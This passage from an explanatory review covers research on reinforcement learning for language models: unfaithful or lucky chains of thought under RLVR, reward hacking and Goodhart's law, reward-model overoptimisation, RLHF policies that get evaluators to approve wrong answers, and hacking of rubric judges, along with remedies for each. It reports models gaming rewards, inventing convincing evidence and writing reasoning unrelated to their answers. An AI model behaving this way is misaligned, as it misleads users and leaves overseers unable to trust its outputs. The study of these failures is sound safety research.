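4. Since α is greater than β, the advantage is positive for correct chains and negative for flawed ones. So the updates should make correct reasoning more common.

This result holds on average, because a single flawed chain that reaches the right answer by luck gets the same reward as a perfect one. If flawed chains nearly always reach the right answer, as they might on problems the model has memorised, α − β is close to zero and training does little to favour one kind of chain over the other.

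The last step can also fail when the assumption holds. In the example with familiar problems, suppose every right derivation is sound and every recalled answer comes with invented steps. Sound chains then make up 21% of the responses and are always right, while the other 79% are right 71% of the time. So α is 1, β is 0.71, and sound chains have the higher average advantage. But the policy can't attempt only the derivations that will succeed, so the update still moves it towards recall, and sound chains become rarer. The conclusion follows only if training can make sound derivations more common without making failed ones more common too. Real training can do some of this, because it also penalises the slips that spoil a derivation.

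Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption may not always hold. A base model can have mistaken habits that happen to produce right answers, and RLVR may then strengthen those habits.

Wen and colleagues also tested the idea on a 32-billion-parameter model, which is large for published work on this question. Earlier studies had used Pass@K, the probability that at least one of K attempts has the right answer. In 2025 Yue and colleagues found that base models often catch up with their RLVR-trained versions when K is large, and concluded that RLVR only makes a model more likely to use solutions it already had. Wen and colleagues suspected that many of the base model's extra successes were lucky, so they required the chain of thought to be correct as well. An 8-billion-parameter model judged the chains, and the researchers checked some of its verdicts by hand. By this stricter measure,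 the trained model stayed ahead on two sets of problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), even with 1,024 attempts per problem. The difference was less clear on two easier sets, and the trained model showed no improvement on a set that includes many physics problems.

After 180 steps of their own training run, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly almost every time, but a substantial share of those correct answers still came with flawed reasoning. GRPO learns from differences in reward between responses in a group, so once every response is correct, it no longer pushes the model to fix the remaining flaws.

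Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, looked for changes inside a 1-billion-parameter model during RLVR, testing it on grade-school arithmetic at 13 checkpoints. They planted three kinds of mistakes in its reasoning and trained probes to detect them from its activations. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the probes' scores stayed between 0.80 and 0.84 for one kind of mistake, and showed no trend for any of the three. Another probe, trained to tell early checkpoints from late ones, scored 0.93 at the final answer but little better than chance at the intermediate steps.

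They conclude that RLVR changed what the model gave as its answer but not how it represented mistakes. But first-try accuracy rose only from 58.0% to 61.3%, so there was little improvement to explain. Their first checkpoint also came after 200 training steps, whereas Wen and colleagues saw sound reasoning improve within the first 20 steps of their run. The runs differ in many ways, but they could easily have missed an early change inside the smaller model.

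### Whether the answer depends on the written steps

A chain of thought may be correct and still have played no part in producing the answer. A model could settle on an answer from the question alone and then write out plausible steps. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) introduces a measure of how much the steps contribute to the answer and another of how much someone else could learn from them.

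Causal importance of reasoning (CIR) measures how much the written steps change the model's answer. The researchers cut a chain of T tokens off after the first k and make the model answer at once. If p_k is the probability it gives to its eventual answer at that point, and p_T the probability with the whole chain, then

CIR = (1/T) Σ JS(p_k, p_T).

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. If a model gives its answer a probability of 90% before writing anything, and that probability doesn't change, CIR is 0. If the probability is 10% for the first half of the chain and 90% for the second half, CIR is about 0.18 with natural logarithms.

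Sufficiency of reasoning (SR) measures whether the chain is enough to determine an answer without the question. Yu and colleagues delete the answer from the chain and ask a second model to follow the steps, once with the question and once without it. SR is 1 if the second model gives the same answer both times and 0 if it doesn't. They consider this a lenient test, because a chain can pass with some steps missing.

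They trained a 3-billion-parameter model separately on each of 40 tasks, mostly puzzles and short mathematics problems, and rewarded only the answer. CIR fell on 19 tasks and SR on 17. On 18 tasks, CIR finished below 0.1, so the model's answer was largely fixed before it began to reason. On a task that involved rotating and cropping grids of numbers, the model's accuracy improved while its reasoning shrank to a vague plan. Another model, trained on a number puzzle called futoshiki, ended up writing only "reasoning process here", a placeholder from its instructions.

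To find out whether the reasoning was needed, Yu and colleagues retrained the model, making it answer immediately. On the tasks where CIR and SR both ended up low, it did about as well as the version that reasoned, and slightly better on average. On the other tasks, the version that reasoned scored 18 percentage points higher.

A low CIR doesn't show that a model lacks understanding. People can rotate a small grid in their heads, and a network may be doing something similar in its activations. On Hills's account, understanding depends on whether it can do this with grids it has never seen. But someone who reads a chain with a low CIR to learn how the model got its answer, or to check the answer, will be misled.

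Reasoning improved where the model couldn't do well without it. CIR and SR rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy increased by more than 50 percentage points. On the hardest level of a standard set of mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. The largest model tested had 7 billion parameters. Frontier models train on much harder problems, so their results may be closer to those on the hardest level, although a stronger model can also solve more problems without writing out its reasoning.

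### Miracle steps

Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, found that a 4-billion-parameter model trained with outcome rewards sometimes jumped from muddled working to the right answer, like a student who had seen the answer before. Four annotators checked its solutions to competition problems for right answers with unsound reasoning and sorted the faults into six types.

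| Type | What happens | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected preconditions | The model divides by x without checking that x isn't zero, and it happens not to be | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | It cancels the sixes in 16/64 and gets 1/4 | 22 |
| Inductive overgeneralisation | It tries a few cases and declares a rule that happens to be true | 21 |
| Miracle steps | After confused or invalid work, the right expression appears with no derivation | 21 |
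| Unverified assumptions | It assumes a triangle is equilateral, which happens to be the case that matters | 18 |
| Irrelevant errors | It gets x = −5 instead of 5, but the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |

Cancelling the sixes is the worse mistake, because that method would fail on almost any other fraction. A model that forgets to rule out zero may still understand the problem well.

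One problem was to find every pair of functions that satisfies an equation. The model tried two pairs that didn't work, then gave the correct pair without explaining where it came from. It checked the pair for n = 1 and wrote that it was the only solution.

To see where such answers came from, Mang and colleagues prevented the model from writing any reasoning and collected its 64 most probable answers to each problem. The correct answer was among them for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the problem set. The rate was 83% for problems whose solutions contained miracle steps and 63% for those whose solutions were unsound in other ways. Random guessing cannot explain this. Answers to AIME problems run from 0 to 999, so 64 random guesses would include the right one only 6.4% of the time.

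The researchers think the model had memorised some of these answers in pre-training, though they admit that the evidence is only a correlation. The model's wrong candidates tended to be about the right size for the problem, so it may also have been doing some rough calculation without writing it down. Either way, it could reach the answer without using the written solution, as in the example of recall, and an outcome reward reinforces this whenever the answer is correct.

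Larger models also reached right answers through unsound reasoning. Mang and colleagues picked 32 problems that the small model had answered correctly at least once but never for sound reasons, and gave them to four leading models of 2025. Annotators found unsound reasoning in 4 of GPT-5's 29 right answers, 8 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 27, 11 of Claude Sonnet 4's 26 and 12 of o4-mini's 25. The problems were chosen because they invite this kind of failure, so the rates on ordinary problems are probably lower. o4-mini also wrote so briefly that the annotators could not always tell whether it had skipped a step or only left it out of the text. Current models are much stronger, but these results don't show whether they make fewer unsound arguments or only make them more convincing.

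### Rewarding more than the answer

One remedy that takes little extra work is to train the model on some good reasoning before RLVR begins. Yu and colleagues took eight tasks on which CIR and SR had both ended near zero. They asked a stronger model to solve some examples as though teaching a student, trained their own model to reproduce the reasoning but not the final answers, and then ran ordinary RLVR. The table gives approximate values at the end of training.

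| Worked examples before RLVR | CIR | SR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | Below 0.1 |
| 2 to 8 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy levelled off at about 30% without the examples and reached 50% to 63% with larger numbers of them. This fits the fact that RLVR can do little for careful reasoning that the model hardly ever produces. A few dozen examples may make such reasoning common enough for the reward to strengthen.

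Yu and colleagues also tried adding CIR or SR to the reward for a right answer, without any worked examples. Rewarding one generally raised the other too, and accuracy stayed about the same. But once training rewards a measure, a model may raise it without improving what it is meant to measure. A model could increase SR by copying the question into its reasoning, so the researchers checked the results with a stricter version that removes restatements of the question, and that version also improved. They did not make a similar check for CIR, which a model could presumably raise by delaying its decision until late in the chain.

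Process rewards are another remedy. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) explains that, with these rewards, GRPO sets each token's advantage to the sum of the normalised rewards for the steps that come after it. A good step can therefore earn credit even if the final answer is wrong.

*Reward Granularity in RLVR* (Palandye, Glick and Kaul, 2026) compared process rewards with outcome rewards on grade-school arithmetic, using a model with only 0.5 billion parameters. The process reward was the share of the model's steps whose result matched a step in a reference solution. The model reached 63.7% accuracy with process rewards alone and 53.8% with outcome rewards alone.

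Their summary says that process rewards also made the reasoning more valid, but their detailed results suggest the opposite. In a sample of 45 questions, the process-trained model produced 10 valid chains, compared with 18 from the outcome-trained one. The process-trained model wrote long solutions that often contradicted themselves. A reward that was nine parts process and one part outcome gave 27 valid chains and 61.1% accuracy. With so few questions these numbers are rough, but the failure makes sense because the process reward counted matching numbers without checking whether one step followed from another. Kvanvig and Grimm think understanding consists of those connections.

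Mang and colleagues made the reward depend on the connections in a solution. For each training problem, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a ten-point marking scheme that could require, for example, that a solution state its conditions and show how each step leads to the next. A 4-billion-parameter model learned to mark solutions with these schemes, and its marks replaced the outcome reward.

Verified Pass@1024 is the probability that at least one of 1,024 attempts has both a right answer and sound reasoning. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, it rose from 26.7% with outcome rewards to 62.6% with the marking schemes, or from about 8 problems to about 19. Miracle steps fell from 175 to 50. Errors that didn't affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, probably because the solutions were longer.

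In this experiment, Gemini wrote the marking schemes, supplied the marks used to train the reward model, and judged which solutions were sound in the final comparison. Its verdicts agreed with human annotators 88% of the time and didn't seem to favour either model, so the improvement is probably real. But Mang and colleagues can't separate the effect of the marking schemes from that of a strong teacher. If training continues for long enough, the model can also learn to exploit a fixed marker, which is a form of reward hacking.

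The researchers tried all these remedies on models with at most 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the model in Amazon's recipe has.

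## How proxies for understanding are exploited

A model trained for long enough on a judge's scores may learn to earn high scores without having the quality they are meant to measure. Suppose a company wants a model whose explanations of science give people real insight. A judge scores how insightful each explanation seems, and training raises that score. This can go wrong in several ways.

### Four related terms

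Reward misspecification is a fault in the reward itself, and it exists even if no model is ever trained on that reward. If the judge scores striking analogies highly whether or not they are accurate, an explanation that compares the Moon to a giant magnet may outscore a correct account of the tides.

Reward hacking occurs when training exploits such a fault, as it did with the robot hand. Here, the policy starts putting a striking analogy into every explanation, which raises its scores but doesn't improve readers' understanding of the tides.

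Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once people aim for it. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe et al., 2022) attributes it to a 1975 paper by Charles Goodhart on monetary management. For example, a striking analogy might have been a fair sign before training that the writer had thought hard about the subject, but a judge can infer very little from one once every explanation has one.

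Goal misgeneralisation can happen even if the judge never makes a mistake. Suppose every training question concerns a popular misconception. A policy could earn full marks by learning to contradict what most people believe. If it is later asked why it gets dark at night, it would then give an explanation that doesn't involve the Sun. The judge would have marked that answer down, but the question never came up in training.

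*Reward Function Design*, a companion to the essay on penalties for lying, treats reward hacking and Goodhart's law as near-synonyms but keeps goal misgeneralisation separate. Its clearest example of goal misgeneralisation is that many people avoid an addictive drug that their brains would reward them for taking. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A better judge would help with the false analogies, while the answer about night needs more varied training questions.

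### When a proxy is safe to maximise

Skalse and colleagues asked when raising a proxy can never make things worse. Write J₁(π) for the average reward that a policy π earns under one reward function and J₂(π) for its average under another. The pair of reward functions is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

If J₁ is the judge's score and J₂ is real insight, the pair is unhackable when no switch from one policy, π, to another, π′, raises the score and lowers the insight.

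That is a demanding condition, even for a judge who ranks explanations correctly. Suppose a model can write three explanations of the tides.

| Explanation | Real insight | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| Poor | 0 | 0 |
| Fair | 1 | 2 |
| Excellent | 3 | 3 |

A policy that always writes the same explanation can't gain score and lose insight by switching to another. But language models usually sample their outputs, and a policy that writes the poor explanation half the time and the excellent one otherwise averages 1.5 on both measures. If training moves it to the fair explanation every time, its score rises to 2 and its insight falls to 1. With the other two scores fixed, the judge could rule out such changes for every mix of explanations only by giving the fair one exactly 1.

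Skalse and colleagues prove that this holds generally. Over the set of all stochastic policies, meaning those that may choose at random, two reward functions are unhackable only if one of them is trivial or the two are equivalent. A trivial reward is the same for every policy, and equivalent rewards rank all policies in the same order. The argument is simplest for policies that can toss a coin at the start and remember the result:

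1. If the rewards are unhackable and neither is trivial, some policy is best under both and some policy is worst under both.
2. Following the best policy with probability λ, and the worst one otherwise, can produce any average in between under either reward.
3. So any other policy π does as well as the mixture with λ = α under one reward, and as well as the mixture with λ = β under the other.
4. If α and β differed, a mixture halfway between them would beat π under one reward and lose to it under the other, which would make the pair hackable. So α equals β for every policy, and the two rewards rank all policies alike.

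The result still holds if we consider only nearly optimal policies, or only policies that almost always take the same action, because both sets leave room for small policy changes in every direction. But if the set of policies is finite, there is always some unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward.

Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that either cleans or skips each of three rooms, all equally important to its owner. A reward that leaves out only the kitchen is unhackable, since the robot never scores higher by doing less good. A reward for the attic alone can be hacked, because the robot scores higher by cleaning only the attic than by cleaning the other two rooms. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) narrows the set of policies to two, a reference policy and the best one for its proxy, and proves that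 the proxy is unhackable relative to those two.

A language model's parameters can change by tiny amounts in any direction, so training doesn't confine it to a short list of policies. But a hackable reward need not lead to hacking. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict", partly because it counts excellent behaviour that the proxy undervalues, even if training would never find it. Their example is a robot that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) also finds the definition too restrictive, and argues that a useful one should distinguish a reasonable proxy from a reward unrelated to the goal. The harm a reasonable proxy does depends on how strongly training optimises it and what its errors are like.

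### Picking the best of a hundred answers

Suppose a judge's score S is the sum of an answer's quality Q and its polish P. Quality and polish are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A developer uses best-of-n sampling, generating 100 answers and keeping the one with the highest score.

1. The highest of 100 standard normal values is 2.51 on average. That would be the expected quality if she could select for quality itself.
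2. The score has a variance of 1 + 1 = 2, so its standard deviation is √2, or about 1.41. The best of the 100 scores is therefore 1.41 × 2.51 = 3.55 on average.
3. Quality and polish vary equally and independently, so on average each accounts for half of any given score.
4. The best-scored answer therefore has an expected quality of 1.77. Its other 1.77 points are polish.

She gets 71% of the quality she could have had, and that share stays the same no matter how many answers she samples. The judge overrates the winning answer, but that answer still gets better as she samples more.

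This stops being true if polish has heavier tails, so that extreme values are much more common. A Cauchy distribution looks like a bell curve near the middle, but about 1 in 100 draws is above 30, which practically never happens with a standard normal variable. An answer with extreme polish might contain a phrase that happens to make a judge model give it an absurdly high mark. The table gives the expected quality of the chosen answer.

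| Answers sampled | Selected on quality | Selected on score, normal polish | Selected on score, Cauchy polish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.09 | 0.41 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.77 | 0.06 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.29 | 0.006 |

If polish follows a Cauchy distribution, the highest-scoring of many answers is nearly always one with extreme polish. Since polish is independent of quality, that answer is about as good as one picked at random. Choosing the highest-scoring answer from a small set improves quality a little, but the improvement disappears as the set grows.

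Developers often try to limit such effects by penalizing the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the policy and the model it started from. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that this works if the reward's error has light tails. Loosening the penalty then lets the best policy reach any level of real quality. If the error has heavy tails, some policies get arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the original model.

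The Cauchy example suggests why. About three answers in 100,000 have a polish above 10,000. If a policy raises that rate to one in 1,000, those answers add more than nine points to its average score. Yet the KL divergence can stay below 0.004 nats, because the policy has hardly changed otherwise. Kwa and colleagues measured the tails of some real reward models and found them consistent with light-tailed error, but they warn that future sources of reward might have heavier tails.

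### Learning a reward from comparisons

Developers commonly fit the reward model in RLHF with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of choices between two responses. It assumes that each response has a hidden score r and that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))).

The reward model is a network that reads a prompt and a response and outputs a score, r. If two responses have equal scores, the model predicts that a rater is equally likely to choose either. If response A scores 1 higher than the other, its predicted chance of being chosen is 73%, and if it scores 2 higher, 88%. For each comparison, the loss is the negative log of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. The loss is 0.31 if the chosen response scored 1 higher than the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scored 1 lower. In the second case, the update moves the scores further towards the rater's choice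 than in the first.

Only differences between scores affect the loss, so adding 10 to every score wouldn't change it. A score of 3 by itself doesn't mean that a response is good.

The fitted score reflects whatever influenced the raters. If they prefer a polished but wrong account of the tides to a plain, correct one 73% of the time, the best fit scores the wrong account 1 point higher. Collecting more comparisons from the same raters would measure that gap more precisely but wouldn't remove it.

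Reward models also make ordinary estimation errors, which become more serious as the policy changes. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) names distribution shift as a central concern in RLHF, because new responses keep coming from the current version of the policy. These may look less and less like the responses people compared, so the reward model has to extrapolate from those comparisons.

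### Overoptimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, tested how far optimisation can go before it does harm. They used a "gold" reward model in place of human judgement because asking people to rate every response would have been expensive. They then optimised responses against less reliable proxy reward models, using both best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning, and measured how the gold score changed.

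The gold score rose at first and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. For reinforcement learning, the gold score's gain followed

R(d) = d(α − β ln d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and α and β depend on the reward model's size and training data. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = e^(α/β − 1). The gain is back to zero when d is e times as large, which is about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak.

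A larger policy did better overall and gained less from the optimisation, but the gap between its proxy and gold scores was about the same as a smaller policy's. A KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence without measurably improving the gold score.

Later researchers found the same pattern in direct alignment algorithms, which train the policy on people's comparisons without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same formula fits these algorithms well, with GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score. A correction for length did not solve the problem and may have made it worse. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) adds that overoptimisation can begin before the first pass through the training data is complete.

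*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) asks how much more data would help. It reports that performance grows roughly as

√min(ln M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the divergence the policy is allowed. In its experiments, a 70-billion-parameter model supplied the preferences and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters learned from them. If comparisons are the limit, doubling the improvement takes four times the logarithm of M. A developer who started with 1,000 comparisons would need about a trillion.

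Another option is to update the reward model during training. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), a reward model that learned only from an expert model's numerical scores was overoptimised within 200 steps of every update. A version that also learned from the expert's written feedback was considerably more robust, perhaps because it had more information about why a response was good.

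The behaviour a policy learns depends on its reward model. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained policies against two proxy reward models, neither of which checked facts. One gave higher scores for confident details, and in 97% to 100% of tests, policies trained on it invented details about things that don't exist. The other favoured displays of diligence, and policies trained on it deflected 67% to 98% of factual questions. Overall, 41% to 66% of the gain in proxy score had no matching gain in quality.

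Wang and colleagues also tried auditing the policies and penalizing them for unearned reward. At the same expected penalty, frequent audits with small penalties worked better than rare audits with large ones, and random audits were as efficient as targeted ones.

### Evaluators who approve wrong answers

Even when a gold reward model shows that a policy has exploited its proxy, a person might still spot the bad answers. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether policies also become better at convincing people who are trying to catch mistakes.

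They trained 7-billion-parameter models for two tasks. In one, the model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. For the questions, they tried two reward models, a general one trained on users' preferences between chatbots and one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments. For programming, the reward depended on passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because a pilot study had found that people mostly wrote a few simple tests of their own.

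The evaluators were 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per question, and 10 programming students, who had ten minutes per program. They earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether an output came from before or after RLHF.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong outputs approved before RLHF | Wrong outputs approved after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
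| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The outputs were hardly more likely to be correct than before training. When answering questions, the trained models argued for wrong answers more consistently and invented more convincing evidence. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. One such program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests, while the untrained model's program passed 58.3% but failed the evaluators' first test.

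In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the original paper's code and found major bugs that made the training unrealistic and especially prone to reward hacking. These bugs weaken what had looked for some time like strong evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people. In one question-answering setup, the software cut the passages so short that more than four fifths of the examples no longer contained enough information to find the answer, and a policy trained on such examples may learn to be persuasive even if it can't learn to be right.

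When Chandna and colleagues fixed the problems in the experiment with the general reward model and used a newer base model, the policy became more accurate and did not seem to learn to mislead. They didn't rerun the other two experiments. The programming result may reflect a weak reward more than RLHF in general, since a policy trained on two simple tests will tend to pass other simple tests.

The evaluators did approve more wrong outputs, so the wrong kind of reward can make a model harder for people to check. Whether RLHF usually has this effect is less clear. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared models before and after RLHF on tasks that included advising shoppers. The share of top ratings for satisfaction rose by 48%, to more than 80%. Empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and misleading uses of true statements also became more common. The effect therefore doesn't depend entirely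 on the bugs in the earlier study, although this one also rewarded satisfaction rather than accuracy.

### Wrong credit and missing criteria

With a rubric reward, a judge assesses an answer against specific criteria rather than giving an overall preference. A rubric for explanations of the tides could require them to mention the Moon's gravity and say why there are usually two high tides a day. The reward could still mislead if the judge gives an explanation credit for something it doesn't contain, or if the rubric leaves out something important.

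In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated these two problems. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. To find judge errors, they gave the same answers and rubrics to a panel of three leading models. At regular points in training, they counted how many of the trained model's newly credited criteria all three panel models rejected.

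With the weaker judge, the share of wrong credit rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. Both judges made similar mistakes. They gave credit when an answer met only part of a requirement, when they inferred claims the answer didn't make, or when it contained something on roughly the right topic.

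Fan and Yoon (2026) tested this more directly in *MetaRubric*. They took 1,000 answers from training and had a model delete everything that satisfied a particular criterion, leaving only general statements. As a judge, GPT-4o-mini still credited 82.0% of the criteria it had credited before, and GPT-5.4-mini credited 69.8%. In one case, the rubric required asking where a patient lived, and the judge accepted a remark that guidelines vary by region.

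A judge's bias also matters more if the policy can find it early. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added biases to a judge, such as a bonus for certain words or for praising one's own answer. On an instruction-following task, the word bonus led to hacking after about 116 steps and the self-praise bonus after about 478. Early in training, answers with the favoured words had been slightly more likely to succeed at the task, while self-praise had been associated with failure. So a bias may be easier to exploit if it favours something that already accompanies good work. Two of their eight combinations of task and bias produced no hacking.

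Stronger judges did not solve the problem of missing criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the panel to compare answers from the medical policy trained with the stronger judge with those from the untrained model. The panel models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they did not.

Training improved completeness by 1.07 points on a seven-point scale, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. The answers became longer and contained more claims, including more false ones.

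The content of the rubrics probably explains this. Criteria that rewarded the presence of something made up 90.2% of their weight, and only 8.6% went to criteria that required the judge to verify a claim or penalised something undesirable. Rubric writers can fairly easily list what a good explanation of the tides should mention, but nobody could list every false or irrelevant thing a model might add. During training, the share of presence criteria that the policy satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while its success on the other criteria fell slightly.

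Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test whether changing the balance of the rubrics improved the answers, so the link remains a correlation. Their panel also consists of language models, which may make some of the same errors as the judges. But the panel's reversal is hard to attribute to one unreliable judge, because the same models gave both verdicts.

### Changing the rubric

If a rubric stays the same throughout training, the policy can keep earning the same easy credit. For example, it may satisfy "well-organized" on every prompt by starting with a neat summary. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) leaves out a random part of each rubric at every training step. All responses to a prompt get the same reduced rubric, so their scores remain comparable. On average, this doesn't change the direction of the updates, but it makes the signal less reliable for answers whose scores depend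 on one or two criteria.

They trained policies with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters and graded them on questions from other collections, using both the training judge and a stronger one. Without dropout, the stronger judge's score on medical questions peaked at 31.2% after about 240 steps, then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. The table gives averages for the 8-billion-parameter policy between steps 400 and 600. Overclaimed criteria are those that only the training judge accepted.

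| Measure | No dropout | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, stronger judge's score | 28.2% | 29.2% | 30.1% |
| Medical, overclaimed criteria | 40.4% | 38.9% | 37.2% |
| Science, stronger judge's score | 50.4% | 56.8% | 57.4% |
| Science, overclaimed criteria | 37.3% | 29.8% | 29.5% |

The largest gains were 7.0 points on science and, for a smaller policy, 3.0 points on medicine. Giving more weight to the criteria that best distinguished the responses did worse than no intervention, scoring 27.0% on medicine. Dropping similar criteria together worked better than dropping them separately. If three criteria repeat one requirement and each is separately given a 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped only one time in eight, so the requirement usually remains.

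Dropout mainly slows the decline after the peak. On medical questions, the policy without dropout peaked at about the same level as the others, so a developer who knew when to stop training could get much of the same benefit. She could use the stronger judge to find that point, but it costs about 20 times as much to run. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest a cheaper signal. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less probable those answers became when the rubric was removed. This gap was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's scores peaked.

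Another approach is to look for missing criteria before training starts. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has one model write a bad answer that satisfies every criterion, and another revise the rubric so that the answer fails. For example, a rubric for a question about the capital of France might check only for "Paris", so an answer that places Paris in Asia could get full marks. A separate model confirms that each fault is real before the rubric changes, and the process repeats for up to seven rounds.

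The repaired rubrics gave the better of two answers the higher score 77.1% of the time on average, compared with 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in one attempt and 74.0% for the best competing method. Policies trained on the repaired rubrics did best in 13 of 15 comparisons. On one set of questions, the average number of criteria rose only from 4.36 to 4.66, so most of the improvement came from better criteria. But the repairs cover only the faults that the attacking model finds, and a policy in training may find others.

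Fan and Yoon revise the rubric during training, using the policy's own answers to find unclear criteria. They also give credit only if an answer contains the required information and the evidence supports it. On a set of medical research questions, accuracy was 6.0 to 20.4 points higher than with a fixed judge, depending on the model. On a harder set of health conversations, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 8.8% before training and 13.0% after training with the full method. It scored only 9.0% when they restarted training and used the final rubric throughout. They ran each setup only once, but the difference suggests that a rubric helps most when it changes along with the policy's mistakes.

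## Rewards defined as gains in prediction or compression

Even a revised rubric needs a judge to apply it. Some researchers have tried to do without a judge by calculating the reward from the learner's own predictions. People who have just understood something can usually predict or summarise it better than before, and software can measure that improvement.

### Compression progress

Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, described an agent with two parts. A compressor stores everything the agent has seen and done in as few bits as it can, and a controller chooses the next action. The controller's reward is

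r = C(old compressor, history) − C(new compressor, history),

where C is the number of bits it takes to store the history. Both compressors are applied to the same history, so any difference must come from learning.

Suppose the agent sees a string of 1,000 bits that repeats a pattern. At first it stores all 1,000. Once it has found the pattern, it needs only 50 bits for a rule that reproduces the string, so it gets a reward of 950, the number of bits saved. It gets this reward only once, because looking at the string again saves no more bits.

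Schmidhuber calls data beautiful to an observer if they take few bits to store, and interesting only while that number is falling. An agent rewarded for reducing the number of bits earns nothing from flips of a fair coin, because each flip takes one bit to store however much the agent learns. An agent that sits in a dark room soon earns nothing either, because its observations already take almost no space.

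This reward comes closest to Wilkenfeld's account of understanding. C corresponds to his L(H) + L(D | H), and the reward is the decrease in C. A lookup table gets no reward, because it is as long as the data it holds. But this works only if C includes the length of whatever the learner has learned. Otherwise, a large network could memorise the thousand coin flips and receive a reward of 1,000 bits. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (Herrmann and Schmidhuber, 2026) counts the size of the model for this reason. On its measure, memorising moves bits from the data into the network's weights without reducing the total.

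The reward fits Grimm's account less well. The history includes the agent's actions and their results, so compressing it can require knowing what those actions do, which partly answers Sutton's complaint about text prediction. But compressing planetary tables into a zip file would also earn a reward, and the formula doesn't test the learner on cases it hasn't met.

### Surprise and information gain

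The earliest system of this kind, from 1990, rewarded the agent for prediction errors, on the optimistic assumption that it would learn from them. A standard version of that reward is −log₂ q(o), where q(o) is the probability the agent gave to what it then observed. Under this formula, a fair coin flip earns one bit however many flips the agent has already seen. An agent seeking this reward may therefore keep watching static on a television, which researchers call the noisy television problem. In 1991, Schmidhuber changed the reward to depend on the predictor's improvement instead of its errors.

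A version from 1995 used information gain, which measures how far an observation changes the agent's beliefs. If q(w) is the probability the agent gave to a possible world w before the observation, and p(w) the probability it gives afterwards, the information gain is

Σ p(w) log₂ [p(w) / q(w)].

Suppose an agent thinks a coin is equally likely to be fair or to have two heads. The first flip brings 0.81 bits of surprise on average. Of this, 0.31 bits are information about which coin it is, and the remaining 0.5 bits are noise. Once a tail comes up, the agent knows that the coin is fair. Each further flip still brings one bit of surprise, but no information about which coin it is.

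The table compares these rewards with a count bonus, another common curiosity reward, which is larger for observations that have occurred less often.

| Reward | Formula | Earned by flips of a coin known to be fair |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | −log₂ q(o) | 1 bit each, forever |
| Count bonus | 1/√(N + 1), if o has occurred N times | An amount that shrinks but never reaches zero |
| Information gain | Σ p(w) log₂ [p(w) / q(w)] | Nothing |
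| Compression progress | Bits saved on the whole history | Nothing |

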